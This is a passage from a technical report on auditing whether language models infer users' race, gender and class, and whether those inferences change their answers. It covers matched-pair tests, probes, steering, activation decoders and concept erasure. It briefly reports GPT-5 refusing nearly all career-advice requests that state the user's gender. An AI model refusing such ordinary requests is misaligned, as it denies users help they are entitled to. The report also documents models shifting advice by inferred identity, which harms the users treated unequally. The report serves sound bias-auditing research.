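An auditor can separate identity from topic more directly by varying both. One user might mention a Kwanzaa dinner with their family, and another a Kwanzaa lesson for their pupils. If both get the same film recommendations, and a user who discussed something else gets different ones, the topic alone probably caused the change. If only the first user's recommendations change, it is more plausible that the model inferred the user's identity, although a family dinner and a school lesson also differ in other ways.

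Yan and colleagues distinguish audits that state a user's identity from audits that only imply it through a cue. Using both in the same test can help explain why the cue changes an answer. If stating that the user is Black changes the answer in the same way as the cue does, the model may be treating the cue as evidence of race. If only the cue changes the answer, topic or style is a more natural explanation. But the GPT-4 results suggest that training could also produce this pattern by suppressing the response to stated race while leaving the response to the cue intact.

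### Tests of more recent models

An informal test in August 2026 tried several kinds of request on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. In one part, the tester invented two users and hinted at their social class over several messages. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request. The tester asked the model to estimate each user's income only afterwards.

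Gemini estimated the first user's income at about $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at $85,000, but advised them to ask for $147,500 and $145,000. Its advice differed by less than 2%, although its income estimates differed by a factor of about ten. Claude's answers followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income, but cited Aspen and boarding school as clues.

These results show that a model can give nearly the same advice even when it is able to infer a trait. They don't show that Gemini had already inferred the trait when it gave the advice, because the later question may have prompted the inference.

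The tester also asked about chest symptoms under six names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. None of the 40 replies dismissed the symptoms. That is reassuring, but there were only about seven replies per name. A model that dismissed the symptoms 35% of the time for one name would still have a 5% chance of producing no dismissals in seven replies.

When requests depended on taste, the model's answers varied with the user's writing style. It recommended more romances and romantic comedies when a request for a book was cheerful, with a smiling emoji and two exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. Its travel advice included more about safety and wellness for users whose style seemed feminine, and more about adventure and nightlife for those whose style seemed masculine. When the tester asked who had written the cheerful request,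 the model replied that it was probably a woman.

The two book requests differed in spelling, punctuation and tone as well as in the emoji, so they were not a strict matched pair. A cheerful message might also suggest that someone wants a light read, whatever their gender. It is plausible that developers have trained these models to avoid differences in consequential advice while letting them adapt to users' tastes, but a test this small can only suggest it.

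The much larger study of demographic cues included GPT-5.2, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.6. Across the study's three models, names and earlier conversations usually produced little average difference between Black and White users, which fits the informal results for names. Dialect and stated race produced differences more often. After controlling for the cue and the reading level, GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by about $1,240 depending on which race it guessed when asked, only half the gap between Gemini's two recommendations. Distinguishing an effect of that size from ordinary variation takes thousands of answers, so the informal test could easily have missed one.

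### Auditing stored memories

Saved memories are easier to audit than single answers because the system has already written down what it will use later. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, to request their data under the GDPR and donate it. The files recorded each time ChatGPT updated its memory, so the researchers could trace all 2,050 entries to the messages just before them.

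Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed an explicit request to remember something. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category entry, despite OpenAI's stated policy on sensitive information. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o's labels matched human reviewers' labels only 74% of the time.

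An entry that nobody asked for may only repeat what the user wrote. Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each entry with what the user had written and with earlier memories. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some entries may have received low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

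Most of these memories therefore repeated what users had said. An audit of inference has to count the special-category entries that went beyond what users said, and that count can't be worked out from the separate percentages. This dataset has only about 140 special-category entries, so people could check every one by hand.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved 95% of the entries unprompted. The paper reports that 41% of the entries disclosed health information, compared with 21% of conversations, but the higher figure is doubtful. Most of these entries recorded details such as age, gender or occupation. The language model that labelled them also rated 82% of all entries as posing no health privacy risk, so it must have given that rating to at least 1,600 of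 the entries it labelled as disclosing health information. About 3.6% of memories, and a similar share of conversations, were rated as high or extreme risk.

The study's examples are more informative about inference. ChatGPT turned a user's question about current symptoms into a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The user had disclosed the cough, but the note has no date and could make a passing illness look like a lasting condition. An auditor who checks only whether the user mentioned a symptom would miss this change.

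Both studies examined an older kind of memory, in which each entry followed a particular message. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines information from many conversations. An auditor can't trace its output to a single message, but can still run a matched-pair test by giving two new accounts the same conversations except for one cue and comparing what the system stores about each user.

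### Interpreting the results

If a matched-pair test finds no difference, the auditor should report how large a difference the test could have missed. With 385 answers per version and a rate of 50% in both, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points. A larger test can narrow that range, but the result applies only to the cues and requests tested. It doesn't show that the model has not encoded the trait. Gemini gave two users nearly the same salary advice but could still estimate very different incomes for them when asked.

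If the test finds a difference and the versions differed only in the cue, then the cue changed the answers. This shows unequal treatment when the correct advice is the same for both versions, but it does not show that a belief about the user's identity caused the change. In the study of demographic cues, the open model OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the advice of either other model. OLMo-2 may have responded to the wording alone, or it may have inferred the user's race without stating it when asked. An auditor needs access to the model's activations to distinguish between these explanations.

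## Auditing a model through its internal activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for guesses about the user that don't appear in its answers. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that used probes to show users how Llama-2-Chat-13B currently represented their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change these representations.

A dashboard like this misleads its users if the probes measure the wrong thing. Viegas (2024), who co-wrote that work, illustrated the risk with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicted that the user was wealthy, but it might have detected only the association between "Rolls-Royce" and wealth. High accuracy doesn't show whether a probe detects the model's view of the user or only such word associations, because either kind of probe would usually be right.

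### The probing procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model encodes users' gender when they make ordinary requests.

1. Collect conversations from users whose gender the auditor knows, and set some users aside for testing. Other traits should be spread evenly across the groups. If most of the women in the data are young, a probe for gender may learn to detect age.
2. Run the model on each conversation and record its activations at every layer. Researchers often take them at the last token of the user's message, where the model can draw on all the earlier text. The auditor should not append a question about gender, which could prompt the guess.
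3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations at each layer, and choose the best layer using users who are in neither the training data nor the test data.
4. Test the probe on cues it was not trained on. If the training messages state the user's gender outright, the test messages might contain only a name or an occupation.
5. Change the activations along the direction the probe has found, and see whether the model's answers change.

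The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which estimates:

P(woman | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and moving h along it raises the estimated probability that the user is a woman.

Choosing the layer on separate users matters because picking the best layer on the test users would inflate the probe's accuracy. With 200 test users and two equally common groups, a useless probe scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If a model has 40 layers and the probes are independent, the best of 40 useless probes would score nearly 58% on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be mistaken for a weak signal.

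Auditors should expect weak signals from real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to train probes on every layer of a Gemma and a Llama model. Only probes on some of the later layers beat both random guessing and always guessing the largest group. Near-perfect scores mostly come from synthetic conversations, where the cues are much plainer.

### Controls for a misleading probe

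A probe that takes a weighted sum of 5,120 activations has so many adjustable weights that it can almost always separate 1,000 conversations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the trait. To check the test data as well, the auditor can shuffle the labels among users, giving each user the same label in all their conversations, and repeat the whole procedure. If accuracy on the test data stays clearly above 50%, the probe has probably learned to recognize particular users or templates that appear in both the training and test data.

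Garg cites earlier findings that probes can also score well on networks with random weights. Running the procedure on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the score comes simply from passing the text through any large network.

#### A text-only baseline

A classifier that sees only simple features of the text, such as word counts, provides a further comparison. Garg treats its score as a floor and the best score possible from the full input as a ceiling. The difference between them is the headroom, the range in which a probe can show that the model has computed something beyond the simple features. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is:

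U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Chen and colleagues' conversations, word counts set a floor of 92% for gender, and the best probe scored 94%. If the ceiling is 100%, the probe achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor, though a two-point gap could easily be noise. For education, the probe did slightly worse than word counts.

The auditor has to use a deliberately simple classifier to set a lower bound on how accurately the trait can be predicted from text, and can estimate the upper bound with a strong language model that reads the same text. The auditor can also train one linear classifier on word counts and another on word counts plus activations. If the second is no more accurate on new users, the activations have added nothing that a linear classifier can find.

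Garg's own experiment shows why a lower probe score doesn't always mean a weaker representation. Small transformers had to infer how much a set of simulated studies disagreed, and Garg probed them for a quantity that depended on this disagreement. When Garg changed the kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the score fell because the data had become less informative, not because the representation had deteriorated. An auditor who compares raw scores between long conversations and single requests, or between English and another language, could likewise mistake less informative data for a weaker representation.

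#### Other people and neutral messages

Users often write about other people. A probe that responds to any mention of a wealthy person will work well on test messages in which users describe only themselves, then fail when a user complains about a rich landlord. The test data should include messages in which the user and another person have opposite traits. For the Rolls-Royce example, the auditor could add "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" and "I wash Rolls-Royces for a living." A probe that still predicts a wealthy user is probably detecting the mention of a Rolls-Royce rather than the model's inference about the user.

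Another useful test is to change the user partway through a conversation. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a LessWrong post, describes training probes for user age on all 28 layers of Llama-3.2 3B to study how quickly the model adjusts. A slow change in the probe's estimate is hard to interpret, because either the probe or the model may still be responding to the earlier messages.

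An auditor can find the probe's default by running it on neutral messages, such as a factual question or a request for a short program. A logistic regression always produces a probability, and it might put a typical neutral message at 70% male. A message that scores 75% is then only five points above the default, even though 75% looks like a fairly confident guess. The auditor should therefore report the change from the neutral level. If programming questions score as more male than factual ones, the topic is affecting either the probe or the model's own guess.

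### Why a model may not use a trait that a probe can read

The parts of a transformer read its activations through weight matrices. Suppose that a probe reads gender along a direction v, and that one part of the model reads the same activations through a matrix W. Moving the activations a distance α along v changes that part's input by:

αWv

If Wv is zero, the input is the same for men and women, however well the probe works. A trait can go unused in this way when it is only a by-product of how the model represents a name, or when the model uses it only for tasks other than the one being tested.

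*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) provides a possible example. The study took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and used GPT-4 to rewrite each in two styles. One style used more hedges, tag questions and words such as "we" and "lovely", which women use more often on average, and the other avoided them. Four models tended to answer the first style in plainer language. Adding a man's or a woman's name as a sign-off had no consistent effect on the answers, but probes could still recover the name's gender from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a peak score of 0.717.

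The model appears to encode the trait without using it. However, the paper's results come from GPT-4 unless it specifies another model, so the tests of the answers and the activations may have used different models. Running both tests on Llama would provide a cleaner demonstration.

The effect of a request's style on the response also doesn't prove that the model guessed the user's gender. Van Koevering and Field found that the model encoded names and gendered wording in nearly identical places, and suggest that it may use wording as a proxy for gender. But a model can encode two kinds of information in the same layers without using one as a proxy for the other. The model may instead be matching the tone of the request, although simple measures of the request's style explained little of the variation in the responses.

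### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether the model uses a direction, the auditor adds it to the activations while the model writes its answer:

h ← h + αv

A positive α moves the model's representation towards one group and a negative α towards the other. If the answers change systematically with α, the direction affects them.

The result is informative about ordinary use only if α is realistic. Suppose the activations of women's messages lie, on average, two units further along v than those of men's messages. Adding two units imitates the usual difference, but adding twenty creates a state that ordinary messages may never produce, and a change in the answer then shows only that the model can respond to such a state. Because any large disturbance may alter an answer, the auditor should also run a separate test with a random vector of the same length. Testing the steered model on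 unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, shows whether steering has damaged it more broadly.

A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the auditor may have intervened at a layer after the model had used it.

Steering alone also doesn't show how much of a cue's ordinary effect passes through the user model. Causal mediation analysis addresses this. Take a matched pair with messages x₀ and x₁, and let m₀ and m₁ be the model's gender readings for them. Write Y(x, m) for the answer the model gives when it receives message x while the auditor sets the reading to m. Then:

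Total effect = Y(x₁, m₁) − Y(x₀, m₀)

Indirect effect = Y(x₀, m₁) − Y(x₀, m₀)

Suppose the model recommends a salary of $100,000 for the first message and $99,000 for the second. The auditor runs the first message again, changing only the gender reading to match the second. If the recommendation falls to $99,700, the reading accounts for $300 of the $1,000 difference. The rest may come from the wording, the topic or a representation of gender that the probe missed.

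*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the dashboard study, applied mediation analysis to several open models. It found linear directions for the same four traits in every model, and the analysis suggested that these directions helped determine the answers. Steering along them changed both the style and the content of the output. The paper, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, also describes protocols for handling confounding variables.

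The calculation assumes that the auditor can change the gender reading without changing anything else. But a direction for gender may also carry information about formality or subject matter, in which case part of the $300 would be due to them rather than to gender.

### Indirect cues in four open models

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether probes transfer to indirect cues. It studies Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. To train the probes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor, with every combination equally common. Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. Another 500 prompts, taken from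 collections of search queries and programming problems, revealed nothing about the user. A quarter of the prompts were translated into ten other languages.

The probes detected stated traits almost perfectly in the three larger models, with AUCs above 0.98. The AUC for OLMo was 0.92, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Scores stayed high when users implied a trait by mentioning a family role, such as "as a father", and for more than five turns after the trait came up.

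Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that searched for "I'm a woman" would also do well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report neither a text-only baseline nor a test with shuffled labels. They also applied the same probes to messages that mention only a name, an occupation or a preference. Those results are more informative, because word counts learned from "I'm a woman" could not transfer to a message about being a nurse, where "nurse" would be a new word.

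For Magistral, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. The researchers also compared the probes' readings for 50 occupations, using 25 prompts for each, with US employment statistics. The table gives Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two lists are in the same order.

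| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The readings also agreed with human stereotypes. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. When two items differed clearly in the survey, GPT-OSS put them in the same order 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% of the time for class, compared with 50% expected by chance.

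Agreement with population averages is weak evidence of accuracy for individuals. For example, a model that represents every nurse as female will match the employment statistics well but misclassify every male nurse.

#### The link to the training data

OLMo's developers published its training corpus, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of these associations. They drew about a thousand snippets for each occupation and sport from a sample of 10 billion tokens, and used GPT-5 to label the gender of the person doing the job or playing the sport. The share of women in the snippets correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports.

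This result would be expected if a model learns from its pre-training text that nurses are more often women. But as the researchers acknowledge, the correlation doesn't establish the cause. A direct test would require training two models on corpora that differ only in the gender of the people in such snippets, then comparing the readings.

#### A reading of the user or of the word

Earlier research, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, found gender, race and class associations in word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to female words even when nobody has described a user. A probe trained on "I'm a woman" could therefore also work on "I'm a nurse" by picking up the associations of the word "nurse".

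The third-party sentences in the training data reduce this risk for stated traits. The paper's examples don't extend this control to indirect cues. Doing so would mean comparing "I'm a nurse" with "A nurse called me back this morning." If the probe gave the same female reading for both, it would not be measuring the user. An auditor could also apply the probing procedure to the word embeddings alone and count only what the later layers add.

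Steering provides some evidence that the directions affect what the models infer about the user. The researchers asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. As they increased the steering along the matching direction, the answers moved from one option to the other. But because the models were asked to guess, these results don't show that the same directions change advice when nobody has asked for a guess about the user.

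#### What the career advice adds

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested advice separately, without steering. They asked GPT-OSS and GPT-5 which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, suited the user better. Users stated their gender in one condition, while in the other the system prompt contained a "memory" that the user practised a certain sport.

GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". When the prompt mentioned a sport instead of a gender, it answered, and recommended male-stereotyped jobs in 82.7% of cases for male-associated sports and 62.5% for female-associated ones. The second figure is ambiguous because the paper's method section refers to "stereotypical" recommendations, which could mean jobs that match the gender associated with the sport. On that reading, GPT-5 recommended male-stereotyped jobs in 37.5% of cases for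 female-associated sports, and the gap between the two groups was about 45 percentage points instead of 20.

Either gap would be a substantial change in advice. But the researchers had no access to GPT-5's internal activations, so they couldn't measure how it represented the user. They chose the sports using probes on other models. A sport may also affect the advice directly, since someone who boxes might seem suited to physical work regardless of gender. The confidence intervals, about five points either way, account for variation in the model's outputs but not for the choice of sports.

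Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that the effect of sports matches that of stated gender. But the stated-gender figures, 68.1% and 61.8%, come from GPT-OSS, so they are a poor comparison for GPT-5. The GPT-5 result shows at most that refusing explicit questions about gender does not stop gendered cues from changing the advice.

GPT-OSS is the better test case because the researchers could examine both its activations and its answers. It recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often when its memory contained a typically female first name as when it contained a male one, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names. The researchers still need to change the gender reading in these same conversations to see whether the difference disappears.

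### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A probe can detect only a trait it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible method, LatentQA, in which a second language model receives the audited model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An auditor could ask what religion the model has inferred for the user without training a classifier for religion.

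The decoder learns from examples that combine activations, a question and the correct answer. To create an example, researchers can give the first model a hidden instruction and then record its activations only while it processes the text that follows. This prevents the decoder from copying the instruction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may still produce made-up answers.

#### Comparing the decoder with the model's behaviour

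*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization Transluce, adapts LatentQA to user models. The paper argues that a decoder's correct answer is the trait the model acts on, which may differ from the user's real trait. It calls the trait the model acts on the model's revealed belief. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, an answer in euros reveals a belief that the user lives in France or nearby.

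The researchers generated prompts covering 80 attributes, each with a system message that revealed the attribute and a question whose answer might depend on it. Another language model judged what assumptions about the user each answer reflected. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers kept the examples in which the answer matched the attribute, about a fifth of 399,232 candidates. The decoder therefore learned from cases in which the model had clearly acted on the trait, and high scores on similar data don't show how often the model does so.

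A harder test used real conversations from PRISM. The 8B decoder matched users' reported gender 61% of the time, against 56% when the researchers asked the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real genders did. A probe trained on real traits learns whatever in the activations helps predict them, including information the model doesn't use, so an auditor who wants to know what the model acts on should use revealed beliefs as labels where possible.

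Revealed beliefs are hard to measure. Asking Llama to "write a story about me" almost always produced a female character, whatever the conversation. The researchers found only two prompts that worked for gender, a request for the user's obituary and one for a Wikipedia-style box of biographical facts. Both effectively ask the model to choose a gender, so it may not have held a belief about the user's gender before being asked. They found no suitable prompt for the other PRISM attributes or for the 70B model.

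The larger model's decoder matched users' reported gender 47% of the time, but always guessing the most common gender scored 49.8% in Neplenbroek and colleagues' analysis of PRISM. Although the two studies may have used different subsets of the conversations, the decoder's score is not evidence that it detected gender. The decoder did beat asking the model directly, which worked at most 26% of the time, perhaps because the model often declined to name a gender.

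#### Checking the decoder by intervention

Choi and colleagues next adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. It usually did when the decoder read every layer, but it changed much less when the decoder read only a middle layer. The two decoders had been about equally accurate at reading traits, so their accuracy did not show which one was reading information the model used.

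Circuit tracing also identified individual neurons that contribute to the model's output, with 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Amplifying the France neurons while the model read a message about kimchi stew made the model more likely to give France as the user's country. The decoder's answer tracked this change reasonably closely, even though the decoder had never seen this kind of intervention in training.

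Auditors also have to interpret the circuits they find, because a neuron can help produce an answer about a user without representing anything about that user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how a model filled in the gender field of a biography after a user described lifting heavy weights at the gym. One of the neurons in that circuit responds to the word "gender" in the template.

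#### Tracing an answer to a short list of concepts

Choi and colleagues' design does not show which parts of the activations led the decoder to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added an encoder that reduces the activations at each token to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The encoder does not receive the question, which the decoder answers using only these concepts. An auditor can therefore inspect the list of active concepts, using descriptions written by another automated system.

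The researchers trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. With enough initial training on web text, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, though it received far less information. In one example, the system message implied that the user was male, and the active concepts for the user's question included the names Jeff and Luis. In another example, with a female user, a concept for female words such as "she" and "girl" was active.

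Agreement between the decoder and the concepts can be weaker evidence than it seems. For 50 harmful requests that a model refused, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. About half of the decoder's replies gave legal liability as the reason for the refusal. A concept connected with legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases, so it can't explain why only about half of the replies mentioned liability. The agreement would be more convincing if the concept were rarely active for harmless requests.

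The evidence was stronger in a test on arithmetic. When the model wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and date-related concepts were active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors.

#### When the stereotype belongs to the decoder

A decoder is a language model with its own associations. Suppose a user writes about lifting weights, and the model's activations encode that topic but no guess about the user's gender. The decoder can associate weightlifting with men and report that the model inferred the user is male. The auditor would then attribute the decoder's stereotype to the model.

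*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) provides evidence of this kind of error. It found that descriptions of a model's activations often reflected the decoder's knowledge more than that of the model being studied. In controlled tests where the two models knew different things, the decoder could fail to report what only the studied model knew.

The risk is especially hard to rule out in Choi and colleagues' design, because their decoder starts as a copy of the model it studies and so has the same stereotypes. The test with the France neurons doesn't rule it out either, because turning up those neurons adds information about France to the activations, and the decoder could use that information to make its own inference about the user.

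Auditors can test whether a decoder's answer reflects what the model inferred about the user or the decoder's own guess from the topic. One test is to give the decoder's base model the user's message as plain text and ask the same question. If it answers just as well, the activations may have contributed only the topic. Auditors can also look for conversations in which the model's behaviour contradicts the stereotype. If a model consistently treats a weightlifter as a woman but the decoder answers "male", the answer came from the decoder.

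### The access problem

Outside auditors of closed models rarely get access to activations, and steering also requires the ability to change them. Choi and colleagues' decoders also require the model's weights, since each decoder starts as a copy of them. Training the larger decoder took eight high-end graphics processors.

Most auditors therefore use open models as substitutes, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did. Results from several open models make it more plausible that a closed model encodes the same traits, because developers train open and closed models in broadly similar ways. But auditors can't tell from these results whether a particular closed model encodes those traits, or how its later training has affected the link between the encoding and its answers. Even within one model family, Choi and colleagues could measure revealed beliefs about gender on PRISM for the 8B model but not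 the 70B model.

A developer could allow an audit without releasing the model's weights. The auditor would supply labelled conversations for training the probes and unlabelled ones for testing, with shuffled-label, third-party and neutral examples mixed in. The developer would run the auditor's code and return only the probes' readings, which the auditor would compare with labels the developer had never seen. The auditor would also need to confirm that the developer had run the model the public uses. As a partial check, the auditor could request the model's answers to the test conversations along with the readings, then send the same conversations through the public service and compare how often each answer appears.

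## Reducing unwanted inference and checking the result

After finding an unwanted inference, a developer can change the prompt, edit the activations while the model writes, redesign the training reward, or give users control over what the system keeps about them. A model that passes the original audit after the fix may still use the trait. The developer may have built the fix from the same cues that the audit used, and other cues may still affect the model as before.

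### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the system to leave demographics out of its answer. This can reduce stated guesses, as Panda and colleagues found when they allowed "unknown" as an answer, but it changes decisions less reliably.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, covering two genders and four racial groups, and a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race and called the person "they". For each answer, they measured the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The table shows the average distance between these log-odds and those for the blind version, so a lower number means the model came closer to deciding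 as it did without knowing the person's gender or race.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind answers. A shift of 1.34 in log-odds raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 79%, but it may not change the decision if one answer was already much more likely.

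The instructions did partly reduce the average gaps between groups. The two results are compatible because an instruction can push the answers for every group towards "yes". If a model would refuse a loan without knowing the applicant's race, but approves it for everyone under the instruction, it treats the groups equally, but its decision has still changed for no good reason. The instructions could also reverse the bias in individual scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction, and women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender.

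Withholding the details from the copy of the model that makes the decision is more dependable. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a redacted request to a fresh copy of themselves, and the models mostly adopted the copy's decision. But when told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool only 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 24%, and 78% of Qwen's redacted requests still contained gendered pronouns. Ordinary software could redact more consistently, but it would require a second query and would still leave in dialect, hobbies and other proxies.

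Instructions that work in a simple test can fail in a fuller prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs to screen and changed only the candidate's name. With warnings against bias in the prompt, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interview at rates within about two percentage points of each other. When the employer's name, location and a description of its culture were added under the same warnings, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. A developer who relies on an instruction should therefore test it in the product's full prompt.

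### Editing the activations

Concept erasure removes a trait from the activations themselves. Let v be a direction of length 1 that runs from the average activations for one group to the average for the other. The simplest edit subtracts the part of each activation that lies along v:

h ← h − (v·h)v

Affine editing instead moves that part to a fixed value b, usually the midpoint between the groups:

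h ← h − (v·h − b)v

If men's messages average 3 along v and women's average 5, simple subtraction sets every message's value along v to 0, while affine editing sets it to 4. A value of 0 may be unlike anything the model normally processes. Karvonen and Marks chose affine editing because subtraction left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

Either edit gives the two groups the same average activations, at least on the examples used to compute v. A linear probe, such as a logistic regression, then predicts group membership no better than the base rate. Karvonen and Marks credit work on an earlier method, LEACE, with showing that equal averages are enough for perfect linear erasure.

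But the trait can survive in a nonlinear form. Suppose that after the edit, some other activation is always 0 for men, and is +1 or −1 equally often for women. Its average is 0 for both groups, so a logistic regression learns nothing from it, but its square is 0 for every man and 1 for every woman. A small neural network or the later layers of the model can learn to compute something like that square. New messages may also contain cues that lie along a different direction from v, and even a linear probe could recover the trait from those.

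Karvonen and Marks found their directions from names in short synthetic scenarios, then edited every token at every layer while the models screened real CVs. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked on anonymized CVs that listed an alumni group from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). This is stronger evidence than the result for names, because colleges played no part in finding the directions. A college also signals prestige and region, but a direction derived from names is less likely to encode those.

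The technique lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt at it that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly on new prompt templates.

#### Removing one cue from a conversation

Yan and colleagues tried a similar edit on conversations in which users never stated their identity. GPT-4o wrote 50 matched pairs of dialogues for each of nine conditions, covering three racial groups, two genders and four age groups. Both dialogues in a pair followed the same outline and ended with the same request for five films, but only one contained identity cues. The researchers gave the dialogues to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

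For each pair of dialogues, the researchers subtracted the activations after the neutral dialogue from those after the dialogue with cues. The size of this difference correlated with the change in the recommendations, reaching 0.87 for cues associated with Asian users in Llama-3-8B. For cues associated with White users, which did not shift the recommendations, the correlation never exceeded 0.34. The difference is therefore a sensible target for removal, although it may reflect the topic of the cue as well as any inference about the user's identity.

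Real conversations usually contain several cues. When Yan and colleagues combined cues to two traits, the recommendations moved 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts. This makes it harder to judge a fix that targets one trait. Suppose a race cue and a gender cue each shift the recommendations by 10 units alone, and by 13 units together. Completely removing the race cue's effect could still leave a shift of 10, so the total would fall by only 3 and the fix would look weak.

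To remove one trait, the researchers averaged its activation differences across dialogues, took out any part shared with the other trait, and subtracted the resulting direction with a strength α:

h ← h − α(v·h)v

An α of 1 removes the part along v exactly. At 5, the highest strength tested, that part changes sign and becomes four times as large, so it is no longer being erased.

The researchers tested three of the models on three pairs of traits, targeting each trait in turn, which gave 18 settings. Films associated with the target trait became significantly less common in seven settings, and films associated with the other trait stayed at the same level in only three of those seven. On Mistral-7B, in conversations with race and gender cues, removing gender cut the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points, or nearly one film in a list of five, and left the share of race-associated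 films almost unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, in conversations with race and age cues, an edit aimed at one trait lowered the shares of both race-associated and age-associated films by more than 10 percentage points. The count of seven may overstate how often the edits work, because the researchers reported results for the edit strength that worked best in each setting.

The edit still usually worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics. On Mistral, that instruction sometimes moved the recommendations towards the stereotype. The edit lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a probe could still recover the trait afterwards, so the edit may have kept the trait from affecting the recommendations without removing it from the model.

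#### Steering towards a stated identity

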